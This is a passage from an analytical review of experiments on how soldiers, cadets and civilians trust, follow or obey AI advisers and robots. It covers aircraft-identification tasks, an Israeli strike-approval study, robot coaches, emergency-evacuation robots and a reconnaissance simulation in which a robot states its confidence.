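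People with perfect practice scores did favour a human analyst's advice over an algorithm's. They changed their answer about 24% of the time after advice from a tested analyst, 20% for a tested algorithm and 16% for an algorithm still in testing.

Horowitz and Kahn were mainly interested in what people knew about AI. They expected a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. They predicted that people who know nothing about AI would avoid it, people who know a little would rely on it too much, and people who know a lot would rely on it about as much as they should. The researchers measured knowledge with two quiz questions, familiarity by asking how people had come across AI, and experience by asking about programming and everyday applications. They then estimated how likely people at each level were to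 change their answer after an algorithm's recommendation.

| Background in AI | At the lowest level | At the peak | At the highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

The curve has the predicted shape, but its height counts people who followed good advice along with people who followed bad advice, so it doesn't measure automation bias. Experts who changed their answers less often might just have been more stubborn. Better evidence comes from participants who had done badly during practice. When those with the least background in AI changed an answer on an algorithm's advice, they corrected a mistake about half the time and replaced a right answer with a wrong one the other half. Those with the most background corrected a mistake nearly 70% of the time. This suggests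 that they were better at telling good advice from bad, at least when their own skill was low.

Only 25 of the 9,016 participants got both quiz questions fully right, so the estimate for the most knowledgeable people depends heavily on the curve the researchers fitted to everyone else.

### The West Point cadets

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to cadets in West Point's required international relations course. They invited 529 cadets, and 236 completed the task for a tiny amount of course credit. The researchers compared these 236 with the 702 people in the nine-country sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

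They tested three hypotheses:

1. Cadets show more automation bias than the public. Officers need to decide quickly, may rely on a machine because they know their own limits, and often lack the technical training to see where it fails.
2. Cadets show less automation bias than the public. They study military technology, learn about AI and expect to depend on such systems in combat.
3. Cadets show less algorithm aversion than the public, because military training encourages the use of decision-support systems.

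The results supported the second hypothesis and contradicted the first. They did not support the third. The paper reports these rates of changed answers:

| Adviser | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 12.1% | 6.5% |
| Human analyst | 11.1% | 6.1% |
| Extensively tested | 11.7% | 8.5% |
| Still in testing | 11.4% | 4.6% |
| All advisers | 11.6% | 6.5% |

Elsewhere, the same paper reports overall rates about twice as high, 23% for the public and 14% for cadets, and does not explain the difference. The 23% figure matches the rate for the full nine-country sample. In both sets of figures, cadets changed their answers about three-fifths as often as the public.

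Neither group treated the algorithm's advice significantly differently from the human analyst's. The cadets were less willing than the other group to change their answers, whether the advice came from the algorithm or the analyst.

The main evidence that cadets had less automation bias than civilians is that they followed wrong advice less often in the easier rounds, an estimated 8.3% of the time versus 18.2%. These rates probably understate the difference, because people could only make this mistake when their first answer was right, and cadets were right more often. If people were about as accurate in the easier rounds as during practice, cadets gave up roughly one in ten right answers when the algorithm contradicted them, and civilians gave up one in three.

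But the cadets may have been less swayed by bad advice because they were better at the task, rather than because of what the army had taught them about AI. They got 77% of their practice rounds right, while the matched civilians got 52%, and people who can do a task have less reason to listen to bad advice about it.

Kahn and colleagues did adjust for practice scores, and the difference between cadets and civilians remained. But the adjustment is weak because five rounds with two options each are a poor test of skill. If all the civilians had been equally skilled, luck alone would have given their scores a standard deviation of about 0.22. The actual figure was 0.25, so around four-fifths of the variance in their scores could have been luck. Adjusting for such a noisy score leaves most of the real difference in skill uncorrected.

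### Were the cadets better calibrated?

Kahn and colleagues call the cadets "better calibrated", which should mean that the cadets followed good advice and rejected bad advice. Their evidence that the cadets followed good advice is poor.

The researchers report algorithm aversion rates of 45.1% for the public and 44.4% for cadets, and conclude that both groups reject correct advice far more often than they follow wrong advice. They say they counted only trials in which the algorithm contradicted the participant, but their totals are about twice as large as that would give and close to the number of all rounds with advice. The 702 civilians each did five easier rounds, and an algorithm gave advice in about four rounds out of nine, which makes about 1,560 rounds with advice. The paper's total is 1,592. For the cadets, the same calculation gives about 524, and the paper's total is 516.

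The totals therefore seem to include rounds in which the algorithm's advice matched the participant's first answer. A cadet who correctly identified an aircraft, received matching advice and kept the answer would then count as averse to algorithms. Since the algorithm was right in about half of all rounds, a rate of 45% mostly shows that people don't change right answers when the advice confirms them. It doesn't establish that aversion was common, or that cadets were just as averse as civilians. The figures of 3.9% and 9.0% for following wrong advice seem to have the same denominator, so they too are shares of all the easier rounds with an algorithm's advice, not just those in which the advice contradicted the participant.

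Cadets also paid attention to testing. They changed their answers nearly twice as often for a tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the matched civilians made almost no distinction. That habit is sensible, and valuable in an army that publishes honest test results. In the experiment, though, tested advisers were right no more often than untested ones, so it couldn't show whether cadets would trust a more accurate machine more.

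The cadets had mixed attitudes toward AI. More of them disagreed than agreed that AI is on balance more accurate than humans, by 6.9 percentage points, whereas the public agreed by a margin of 26.6 points. Cadets were also more likely than the public to call AI dangerous, but they found it more exciting, saw more beneficial uses for it and scored slightly higher on the overall measure of trust.

Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) overstates the evidence. The researchers didn't train anybody or compare trained cadets with untrained ones, and they acknowledge they can't prove training was the cause. The civilians did the task in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and came from nine countries. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

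### A copy of a real targeting system

The aircraft task tests eyesight under pressure, but officers who use targeting software often have to decide instead whether somebody else's intelligence justifies a strike. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) tested that decision on 2,015 Israeli military personnel, a far larger military sample than the other experiments had. Yahli Shereshevsky, a law lecturer at the University of Haifa, conducted the research with Ryan Shandler of Georgia Tech and Michael Gross, also of Haifa.

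The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* describes a plan to have personnel assess target intelligence from either AI or human analysts in simulated scenarios. The researchers rebuilt the interface and functions of a decision-support system that a military had used for targeting, and ran two experiments on the replica. At the outset, they thought personnel might either defer to software because it seems objective or prefer people because software has limits and can't be held to account.

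*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes a study in which trained soldiers were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from an algorithm, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. Shereshevsky and his colleagues found no evidence of automation bias, but he cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

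When participants saw more detailed information, the difference between the software and the officers shrank. Shereshevsky writes that it vanished, but in the abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), he and his co-authors claim only that "explainable AI" features reduced the aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluations. A reader commenting on that post, citing the paper's figures, says the scenarios in the second experiment came with three items of source data. If the data appeared only there, its apparent effect comes from comparing two experiments, and any other difference between them could have contributed.

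The commenter also reports that men, political conservatives and people who felt more vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes. Approval therefore reflects how much people want to strike as well as how much they trust the source of the advice. Comparing approval of the software's proposals with approval of human officers' proposals helps to isolate trust, because someone vengeful has the same reason to approve a strike whether software or an officer proposes it.

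### What aversion means when nobody knows the right answer

The Israeli result is a difference between two approval rates. Both could be high, so it doesn't show that soldiers turned down most of the software's targets. Suppose, for illustration, that officers approved 90% of strikes that human analysts proposed and 80% of those that software proposed. The researchers would correctly report that officers trusted the software less, even though officers approved most of its targets. If a third of those targets were wrong, officers would be trusting the software far too much.

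The finding of no automation bias has the same limit. Personnel didn't favour software over people, but they may have trusted both too readily. That possibility matters because another reader of Schneier on Security found the result hard to reconcile with reports that operators in Gaza approved targets from Lavender, an Israeli targeting system, in as little as 20 seconds.

The preference for people may not have been a mistake. An officer who has worked with intelligence analysts may know that they check their sources and answer for their errors, but may not know anything similar about a piece of software. It would then be reasonable to give the software's report less weight, even if the wording were identical. When the source data is visible, the officer has less need to guess how carefully the report was prepared, which would explain why the gap narrowed.

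The effect of collateral damage also has a simpler explanation than a growing fear of machines. Let *q* be the officer's estimate of the chance that the target is genuine, *V* the value of destroying a genuine target, and *H* the harm to bystanders, which happens whether or not the target is genuine. Leaving aside any further cost of killing the wrong person, the strike is worthwhile if

*qV* > *H*, that is, if *q* > *H*/*V*

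Suppose an officer believes that human analysts are right 90% of the time and the software 85% of the time. If *H*/*V* is 0.3, the officer approves both strikes, so no preference shows. If it is 0.88, the officer approves the analysts' strike and rejects the software's. If it is 0.95, the officer rejects both. The officer's opinion of the software is the same in all three cases, but it affects the decision only when *H*/*V* is between 0.85 and 0.9. Because officers value targets differently, the gap between the two approval rates in a large group would widen gradually as expected harm rises, then close when almost nobody would approve either strike.

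Asking officers how likely each target is to be genuine could show whether high stakes reduce their trust in the software or only expose a doubt they already had. Trust is falling if, as the expected harm rises, their estimates for targets recommended by the software drop further below those for targets recommended by people. If the estimates don't change, the doubt was already there. An army would need to know the difference because test results might correct a mistaken doubt about the software's accuracy, but they wouldn't do much to persuade an officer who thinks a machine should have no part in killing bystanders.

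### Why the experiments disagree

The main studies differ in so many ways that a difference between their results can't be attributed to any one factor. The reversal rates for the aircraft studies below are estimates based on the assumption that people almost never changed an answer when the adviser agreed with it.

| Study | Participant's task | Human adviser as well? | What the participant could check | Result |
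|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holbrook and colleagues | Remember whether a site held enemies or civilians | No | Only their memory | Reversed 58% and 67% of identifications when the robot disagreed |
| Horowitz and Kahn | Identify an aircraft | Yes | A picture, often partly hidden | Reversed about 46% |
| Kahn and colleagues, cadets only | Identify an aircraft | Yes | A picture, often partly hidden | Reversed about 28%, or 13% on the paper's lower figures |
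| Dobos and colleagues | Decide whether to shoot a stranger | No | Video of the stranger | Labels made no detectable difference |
| *Black Box Warfare* | Approve or reject a strike | Yes | Source data, in the version with more detail | Approved fewer strikes on the software's intelligence than on people's |

The findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies made different comparisons. Holbrook and colleagues compared how much people relied on a robot with how much its guesses warranted. The Israeli researchers compared reliance on software with reliance on people. Someone who would reverse 60% of their decisions on the advice of a robot that guesses, and 75% on the advice of an officer who guesses, trusts the robot too much but still trusts the officer more. The participants in the drone experiments may have been like this.

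Including a human adviser doesn't reliably make people averse to the algorithm, though. Both aircraft studies included a human analyst, and the algorithm's advice changed about as many minds as the analyst's did. The Israeli personnel's preference for human advice must therefore come from something else about their study, such as the kind of decision, the danger to civilians or the personnel themselves.

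High stakes, the usual explanation, do not account for the differences between the experiments. Shereshevsky argues that people are often reluctant to rely on machines when the risks are high, and his own study supports him, because the gap was wider when a strike would harm more civilians. But participants deferred most in the drone experiments, which were designed to make the killing feel serious, and less in the aircraft task, which showed no casualties.

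A more promising explanation is that only some participants had a cautious option. An officer who doubts a proposed strike can refuse to approve it. In the drone task, withdrawing was also risky, because surviving enemies would go on to harm civilians. Calling a hostile aircraft friendly is dangerous too. People who distrust a machine may show it mainly when refusing seems safe. This is conjecture, because no experiment has varied how risky it is to refuse. A simple test would be to repeat the Israeli scenarios and tell half the participants that rejecting a genuine target will lead to deaths on their own side.

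Participants also seem to rely less on advice when they can check for themselves. In the nine-country study, people changed their answers about four percentage points more often in the harder rounds, which hid more of the aircraft and left less time. The harder rounds always came last, so tiredness or growing familiarity with the adviser may explain some of the difference. The Australian cadets fit this pattern, since they could watch the stranger on video and ignored the labels.

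Those cadets ignored the labels even though they needed help. The model published by Dobos and colleagues implies that, in the sharper footage, cadets decided correctly about 93% of the time when the stranger came out of a cabin with a rifle, but only about 29% of the time when he carried a camera. They apparently shot most of the people holding cameras. Correct labels did not detectably reduce these errors, although with 81 participants the study could have missed a moderate effect. The cadets seem to have acted independently of the machine because they could look for themselves.

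A warning about errors doesn't by itself explain why the cadets ignored the labels. Dobos and colleagues suggest that they may have done so because the instructions said that some labels could be inaccurate. But participants in the drone experiments followed the robot even though it told them that it made mistakes. The warning may still have had some effect on people who were already confident in what they saw.

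In the Israeli study, giving people more to check seemed to have the opposite effect, bringing the software level or nearly level with human officers. The two findings are compatible if evidence of any kind makes the adviser matter less. Someone who can see the aircraft doesn't need to trust anyone's opinion of it, and officers have less reason to care who compiled the intelligence behind a strike if they can see it themselves. No study has tested this explanation directly, and it leaves open whether source data helps officers reject bad targets or only makes the software's targets easier to approve.

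These experiments cannot show whether the difference between perceiving a target and approving a strike matters in itself, because the people, the stakes and the evidence changed along with the task. Everyone who approved strikes was a member of the Israeli military using a replica of a real system, while everyone who identified aircraft had a picture in front of them.

Training may also explain why the cadets resisted wrong advice, but so may their greater skill at recognising aircraft. Training doesn't make soldiers resist machines in every case, since about half of the robot-advised cadets in the study by Tossell and colleagues changed a moral decision after the robot's first recommendation. The Israeli researchers tested only military personnel, so they couldn't show that soldiers are more averse to targeting software than civilians are. Some of their participants may also have had experience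 with such software, and an officer who has seen it fail has a reason to doubt it that cadets and online volunteers would not have.

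## Do people obey a robot that gives orders or leads them into danger?

Many people do, at least for a while. In laboratory experiments, people who had asked to stop a dull task kept working for about ten minutes when a robot urged them to continue, and more than twice as long when a human coach did. In mock emergencies, most people followed a robot past a safe exit. The US Air Force helped fund the emergency research, but these are not combat studies, and none of the studies reported here has a robot ordering soldiers to use lethal force.

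Taking advice and obeying an order can look the same to an observer. Someone who takes advice thinks the adviser is probably right, whereas someone who obeys an order may think it is pointless or dangerous and carry it out anyway. The robot in the drone experiments only gave advice. To test obedience, researchers have to ask people to do something they don't want to do, or use a robot that is visibly wrong.

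### Urging people to keep working

In the early 1960s, the psychologist Stanley Milgram had an experimenter use a fixed series of verbal prompts to press volunteers to give a stranger what they believed were painful electric shocks. In *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming*, Haring, Satterfield and colleagues (2021) adapted those prompts for a robot coach and a task that was merely tedious.

Participants searched radar images for four types of hostile vehicle, a difficult task that people usually need several hundred images to master. They believed they were practising for a test and could press a button to start it when they felt ready. The first four times they pressed it, a coach called Alex urged them to keep practising. Alex began with "Please continue with practice" and ended by calling more practice "absolutely essential". The fifth press ended the session, and the experimenter revealed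 that there was no test. The researchers measured compliance as the time between the first press and the fifth.

The first experiment had 60 civilians from an American university campus. Their coach was a woman, a small humanoid robot called Nao, or a Roomba robot vacuum cleaner disguised with a printed shell and a camera. The disguised Roomba looked a little like the tracked robots the US military has used. Half the participants had the coach beside them, and the other half saw the coach on live video. The second experiment had 91 cadets at the US Air Force Academy, always with the coach in the room, and added Baxter, a humanoid robot about six feet tall.

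| Coach | Civilians: extra minutes | Civilians: extra images | Cadets: extra minutes | Cadets: extra images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 21.5 | 86 | 27.6 | 121 |
| Nao | 9.6 | 28 | 8.8 | 29 |
| Modified Roomba | 9.8 | 32 | 11.4 | 42 |
| Baxter | not used | not used | 7.8 | 33 |

Participants had practised for about nine minutes before they first asked to move on, so those with a robot coach roughly doubled their time on the task. On average, each robot prompt was followed by nearly two and a half more minutes of work, and each human prompt by five to seven. People also kept up their effort with the robots. They found about the same share of the targets whether a robot or a human coached them, and the cadets spent longer on each image with Nao than with the human.

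We can't attribute all of those ten minutes to the robots, because nobody did the task without a coach or with the same prompts as plain text. More practice also made sense for people who expected a test. After every 25 images, participants saw a score that was rigged to fall just above the pass mark. But they first pressed the button after about 23 images on average, so many of them had probably seen one score at most. Some may have carried on because they thought Alex was right.

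The evidence for a difference between the human and the robots is stronger, because the coaches used the same script and the human ignored any question the script didn't cover. Haring and colleagues cite a similar result from an earlier experiment by Cormier and colleagues, in which people protested sooner and more often against a robot's commands than a person's.

The coach's physical presence had a weak effect. Across all three coaches in the first experiment, people worked for 15.6 more minutes when the coach was in the room and 11.7 when it was on video. This difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.054), but became barely significant when the researchers adjusted for how long each person had practised beforehand (p = 0.047). The number of images did not differ reliably between the two conditions.

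How human the robot looked made no detectable difference to how long people worked for it. On a scale from 0 to 100, Nao scores 46 for human likeness, Baxter 27 and the modified Roomba less than 1, yet people worked at least as long for the Roomba as for the others. But the groups were small, and in the first experiment a rough 95% interval for the difference between Nao and the Roomba extends more than four minutes in either direction. The result rules out a very large effect of looking human but not a moderate one.

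The researchers expected cadets to comply more than civilians because military training emphasises obedience. With the robots, cadets worked for an average of 9.3 extra minutes and civilians for 9.7. The researchers didn't formally test this comparison, and half of the civilians had their coach on video, which may have lowered the civilian average. Even so, nothing suggests that military training made people more obedient to a robot.

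With the human coach, however, cadets worked 28% longer than civilians. This may be because the cadets' coach was in her fourth year and most of them were in their first, so she was senior to them in an institution where seniority matters. If so, the cadets were obeying someone with a place in their chain of command, which the robots didn't have. This is a guess, because different women coached the two groups and the researchers didn't vary seniority.

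Personality did not reliably predict who would comply. More conscientious civilians worked longer for the robots (a correlation of 0.37), but among the cadets the correlation was close to zero.

In an earlier experiment, a small humanoid robot ran the whole session and had people rename computer files by hand. Geiskkovitch, Seo and Young (2015), in *Autonomy, Embodiment, and Obedience to Robots*, report that about half of the participants carried on at the robot's direction after saying they wanted to stop. They found no effect of the robot's body, or of whether people thought it was autonomous or remote-controlled. Obedience seemed to depend more on how much authority people thought the robot had. This result and the cadets' behaviour suggest that a robot's position of authority matters more than its design, at least when the task is only boring.

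### A mock fire with an unreliable guide

Researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology tested whether people would follow a robot when they thought a building was on fire. *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), an account by the university's research institute, GTRI, describes 42 volunteers, most of them students, who didn't know the study's real purpose. They followed a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot", which a hidden researcher controlled, to a conference room, where they filled in a survey and read an article.

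For some participants, the robot first went into the wrong room and drove in a circle twice. For several others, it stopped moving and an experimenter said it had broken down. The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke while the participant was behind a closed door, and the smoke set off an alarm. Participants who opened the door saw the robot, now brightly lit, pointing towards an exit at the back of the building. The doorway they had come in through was in another direction and had exit signs.

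*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* reports that all 26 participants in its main experiment followed the robot, though half had seen it perform badly a few minutes before. Paul Robinette, who ran the study, said that all the volunteers followed the robot, however badly it had performed, but this is true only of the main experiment. He told R&D World that of all 42 participants, 37 followed the robot, two waited beside it and three left by the marked exit.

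The other 16 people took part in smaller trials. For six of them, the robot pointed towards a dark room with a couch partly blocking the door. Gizmodo Australia reported that two squeezed past the couch into the room, two stood beside the robot until researchers fetched them, and two left by the emergency exit. By subtraction, nine of the remaining ten followed the robot and one didn't. At least some of those nine had apparently heard an experimenter say the robot was broken.

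The 26 people in the main experiment did not clearly make a mistake by following the robot. There was smoke in the hallway they had come through, the robot was pointing to a real exit, and they might have expected an emergency robot to know where the fire was. Still, the robot must have had considerable influence, because it drew them away from the familiar way out. GTRI notes that people in emergencies sometimes ignore nearby emergency exits and head for a more familiar entrance.

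The dark room is a better test of obedience, because the participants could see that the robot's directions made no sense. Only two of the six obeyed, though two more didn't leave without the robot. All six said afterwards that they wouldn't trust it again. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, the researchers could persuade people not to follow the robot only by having it make mistakes during the emergency itself.

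In later experiments, people followed robots at similarly high rates when the robot led them to a real exit. In *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation* (2023), Nayyar, Paik and colleagues set off a smoke alarm around people who weren't expecting it, and 95% followed a robot to a distant and less familiar exit.

### Towards the flames in virtual reality

Following a robot towards a fire is harder to defend. Researchers at UC Merced used virtual reality to test whether people would do it, and published the results in *Computers in Human Behavior* in late 2026. A South Korean news report on the study, *화재 속 로봇 말에 5명 중 3명, 비상구 외면하고 불길속으로 향했다* (Hong, 2026), gives the main figures.

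About 300 students wore headsets that showed a virtual copy of the real laboratory. A robot guide twice went the wrong way and admitted its mistake. Some students then faced a simulated fire, with the smell of smoke and hot air from a heater, while others faced a simulated shooting, with recorded screams and breaking glass. When the emergency began, the robot told participants to follow it, and 59% did, walking past safe exits or hiding places towards the flames or gunfire. The figure was 69% for a humanoid robot and 49% for a plainer one. When the robot was switched off, every participant took shelter or hid.

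An earlier paper by the same team, *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2023), explains the method, including several steps to stop people from assuming that the simulation required them to follow the robot. Participants first explored a peaceful building for two minutes with the robot trailing behind them. The robot also told them they could leave through any exit they saw. In the simulated shooting, a large whiteboard was a good place to hide. The robot gave a series of bad recommendations and finally headed for a distant exit near the shooter, although participants had seen simulated bystanders escape through closer ones. In the condition without guidance, the robot announced that there was an emergency and that it would power down.

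All the participants without guidance found safety, so the others must have walked into danger because the robot invited them, not because they had nowhere else to go. The experiment can't show whether the robot's two wrong turns made people less likely to follow it, because there was no comparison group whose robot never got lost.

These results fit poorly with one explanation of the advice experiments, that people defer less when they can check for themselves. The students at UC Merced could see flames or hear shots, and most of them still followed the robot. According to Hong, the researchers think that extreme stress narrows people's attention and judgment and makes them want to stay close to others, which becomes dangerous when they see a fallible machine as a well-meaning companion. If the researchers are right, some participants may not have noticed the exits, and so never compared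 what they saw with what the robot said. The headsets can track eye movements, which could show whether those who followed the robot had looked at an exit.

Wanting a companion would also explain why looking human mattered in this experiment but hardly at all with the coaches. People who generally liked robots were also more likely to follow. The humanoid's advantage was 20 percentage points, but if about 100 people met each robot, the 95% interval runs from roughly 7 to 33, so the true effect could be modest. Looking human also doesn't always help a robot that makes mistakes. In *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary* (Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues, 2026), 50 people talked and made decisions with a humanoid robot. They grew more suspicious when it made errors, especially if it was expressive.

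Participants wearing a headset were in no real danger, so they may have just been playing along. The condition with the robot switched off only partly answers this objection, because people who were playing along would probably have hidden when the robot was off, since they had no other instructions, and followed it when it told them to. The steps to make people feel free weaken the objection, but students in a laboratory may still assume that they are supposed to follow the guide.

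*Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* repeated a physical evacuation in virtual reality, with encouraging results for the method. People chose similar exits, took about as long to leave and trusted the robot about as much. But that robot led people to a distant exit, so following it would only have been inconvenient. The UC Merced robot led people towards flames or gunfire, and they might be less willing to follow it in a real building than in virtual reality.

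Virtual robots may also seem like better companions than real ones. In *Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming* (2026), people who worked with physical robots often described them as limited tools, while those in the virtual version called them supportive. If people follow a robot into danger because they see it as a companion, a virtual experiment could overstate how many would follow a real one.

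### Whose authority is it?

People who obey a robot may be responding to the robot itself or to the people who put it in charge, or they may not know what else to do. Schneier (2016), in *People Trust Robots, Even When They Don't Inspire Trust*, wondered how the Georgia Tech robot would compare with a man in a hazmat suit or an obviously panicky student. One of his readers suggested that the robot might have stood in for whoever had told the participants to follow it.

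In each of the experiments with robot coaches or guides, a researcher had given the robot its role. Haring and colleagues describe their coaches as having "delegated authority". The Georgia Tech researchers considered that people might have followed their robot out of politeness, because they sensed no real danger, or because they thought they had to follow it to complete the experiment.

Delegated authority doesn't explain everything, though. Some of the Georgia Tech volunteers followed the robot even after an experimenter had told them it was broken. But the robot still belonged to the university and was labeled "Emergency Guide Robot", and the experimenter hadn't told anyone to ignore it. Researchers could separate the two explanations by having the experimenter vouch for the robot to half the participants and tell the rest that it had come in from another laboratory by accident.

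People also obey a robot less than a person when both have been delegated the same authority. Participants worked more than twice as long for the human coach as for the robots, although all the coaches had the same introduction and script. Haring and colleagues suggest that social pressure explains the difference. Several participants complained that the coaching didn't help, and a polite person might tolerate that from a human but not from a machine. Some participants talked back to the coach, sometimes in strong language, when they thought nobody was watching.

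A robot may be able to earn some authority through its behavior. UMSI's *Robots are enforcing rules. How they treat people matters* (2026) describes a University of Michigan study which found that people trust robots in positions of authority more when the robots explain themselves clearly and enforce rules consistently. However, trust is not the same as obedience, and people in the emergency experiments followed robots that had done little to deserve trust or obedience.

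The lack of a better guide only partly explains why people followed the robots. At UC Merced, the people whose robot was switched off reached safety by themselves, so the others didn't need a guide. But someone who can manage alone may still follow a confident guide. None of the emergency experiments included a person pointing the other way, so a human guide might have had just as much influence. People also follow other people into danger. In *Human Decision-Making in Crowds in a Virtual Flood Scenario* (2025), which involved no robots, people tended to follow crowds into floodwater. They relied on others more when they had unclear information about where to go, and were less inclined to follow when the water was very high.

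The most plausible account combines these explanations. The people in charge give a robot a role, which makes others willing to listen to it, and stress or uncertainty then makes them less likely to question where it is taking them. If so, a robot would lose much of its influence if a trusted person contradicted it, but no experiment described here has tested this.

An army could give a robot far more authority than any of these experiments did. A commander can order soldiers to follow a machine's instructions and punish those who refuse, whereas the Air Force Academy cadets risked nothing by ignoring Alex. The finding that cadets complied no more than civilians therefore applies only to a robot with very little authority. In UC Merced's *How I AI*, Colin Holbrook says he became concerned about the subject because of plans for drone swarms with a human operator "in the loop", and that his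 laboratory studies when people stop feeling responsible because the robot is "in charge". If soldiers felt that way about a robot their commander had told them to follow, they might obey it more readily than the participants did.

People might also be less likely to obey an order to kill than these requests, because they would have a moral reason to refuse. People who obeyed the coach lost some time, and people who followed the guide put only themselves at risk, but a soldier who obeyed an order to fire would be harming someone else. So the 59% who walked towards danger in virtual reality can't be used to estimate how many soldiers would fire if a robot ordered them to. The cadets who argued with their robot adviser about killing civilians did have moral reasons to object, but the robot was only making recommendations. A direct test would have a robot and a human officer give the same order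 to fire in a simulation, with and without a commander's backing, and count how many soldiers refused each.

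## How do a robot's errors, explanations and apologies change compliance?

People trust a robot less once they have seen it make a mistake, but they don't necessarily follow it less. Those who followed an erring guide robot through smoke had seen it fail only briefly and without consequences for themselves. Someone who searches building after building with a robot finds out each time whether its advice was right, which gives them more chance to learn when to ignore it. In experiments of this kind, people were better at choosing when to override the robot if it told them how sure it was, but admitting a mistake made no detectable difference to what they did.

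### Searching buildings with a robot

Researchers at the University of Southern California and the US Army Research Laboratory built an online simulation of a reconnaissance mission. A robot enters each building first and declares it safe or dangerous. It has a camera that can spot gunmen, a microphone that can pick up suspicious conversations, and a sensor for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The person then goes in with or without protective gear and finds out whether the robot was right. The gear always works, but it takes time to put on and take off. Meeting a threat without it brings a much larger penalty. The person complies by wearing the gear if the robot said "dangerous" and going without it if the robot said "safe".

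Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016), in *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams*, tested 202 American online workers, who each searched three towns of eight buildings. Putting on protective gear took 30 seconds, as did taking it off. Anyone who met a threat without the gear died, and the team then had to search the whole town again. Some participants had a robot that was always right. The others had one with a faulty camera that could miss gunmen, so it sometimes called a dangerous building safe but never raised a false alarm.

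The robot chose its advice using a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard method for acting on indirect evidence. It estimated the probability that a building was dangerous, updated the estimate with each sensor reading, and gave the verdict with the best expected outcome for its partner's health and the team's time. The researchers turned parts of this calculation into sentences. One version of the robot gave only its verdict. Another also reported what its weapons sensor and camera had detected, and a third added what its microphone had picked up. The fourth stated its confidence, for example 78%.

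The confidence figure was useful because the way the robot failed made the figure drop when the robot was wrong. When the broken camera detected nobody but another sensor detected trouble, the conflicting readings lowered the robot's confidence.

*Is It My Looks?* (Wang, Pynadath and colleagues, 2018) repeated the experiment with 61 cadets at an American military academy. Each cadet carried out eight missions of 15 buildings, believing that each mission used a new robot. Every robot misjudged three buildings per mission. Some robots stated their confidence, and some admitted each mistake and promised to learn from it.

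### When ignoring the robot makes sense

In the cadets' version, the gear took 20 seconds to put on and 20 to take off. An injury cost three minutes, and the team had ten minutes to enter all 15 buildings. Wearing gear therefore cost 40 seconds per building, and going without cost 180 seconds if there was a threat. If *p* is the probability of a threat, gear saves time on average when

180*p* > 40, that is, when *p* > 22%

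A cadet should therefore wear gear whenever the robot says "dangerous", and also whenever it says "safe" with less than about 78% confidence. At 70% confidence, there is a 30% chance of a threat, and a cadet without gear loses an average of 54 seconds. At 90% confidence, the average loss is only 18 seconds, which is less than the delay from putting on the gear.

Suppose the robot correctly calls five buildings dangerous and calls the other ten safe, but three of those ten contain gunmen. A cadet who always follows the robot spends 200 seconds on gear and loses 540 seconds to injuries. The total of 740 seconds exceeds the ten-minute limit, so the mission fails. Wearing gear in every building takes 600 seconds, which leaves no time to search. If the robot only labels each building safe or dangerous, the cadet can't do much better, because the cadet has no way to tell which of the ten "safe"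 buildings contain gunmen.

Now suppose the robot reports low confidence in four of the ten "safe" verdicts, including the three wrong ones. The cadet overrides those four and wears gear in nine buildings altogether, which takes 360 seconds. One of the four overrides is unnecessary, but it wastes only 40 seconds.

The calculation assumes that the robot's stated confidence is accurate. A robot that stated 95% confidence even when it was wrong would lead the cadet into all three ambushes.

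### Better choices or just more acceptance?

The published averages make it possible to estimate how often people overrode good and bad advice. As before, *a* is the robot's accuracy, and *f* and *d* are the chances that a person overrides right and wrong advice. Let *o* be the share of all advice they override, which is 100% minus compliance. Then:

*o* = *af* + (1 − *a*)*d*

team accuracy = *a* + *o* − 2*af*

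The second equation gives *f*, and the first then gives *d*. The table uses 80% as the faulty robot's accuracy in both studies. The last two columns are estimates from these equations, and the other columns are the researchers' figures.

| Participants | What the robot added to its verdict | Stated trust (1 to 7) | Compliance | Correct decisions | Wrong advice overridden | Right advice overridden |
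|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers | Nothing | 4.31 | 74.2% | 71.9% | 44% | 21% |
| Online workers | Two sensor reports | 4.28 | 77.0% | 74.0% | 43% | 18% |
| Online workers | Three sensor reports | 6.07 | 81.5% | 87.0% | 64% | 7% |
| Online workers | Its confidence | 6.15 | 84.6% | 91.9% | 68% | 2% |
| Cadets | Nothing | 2.99 | 89.3% | 69.0% | About 0% | 14% |
| Cadets | Its confidence | 5.07 | 78.9% | 85.1% | 66% | 10% |

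The confidence figure clearly helped people decide when to override the robot. Always following the robot would have made them right in 80% of buildings. Both groups did better than that when they saw the figure and worse when they didn't.

Compliance fell by about ten percentage points among the cadets, who had been following too much bad advice. It rose by about the same amount among the online workers, who had been rejecting too much good advice, though that rise was not statistically significant. The same information corrected both faults, but a researcher who looked only at compliance might have concluded that explanations make soldiers more sceptical and civilians more accepting.

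Stated trust is also a poor guide to compliance. The cadets trusted the robot much more when it stated its confidence, but followed it less. Online workers rated the faulty robot's ability at 6.15 when it stated its confidence, and others gave a perfect robot that did the same 6.18. They apparently valued a robot that let them work around its mistakes about as highly as one that didn't make any.

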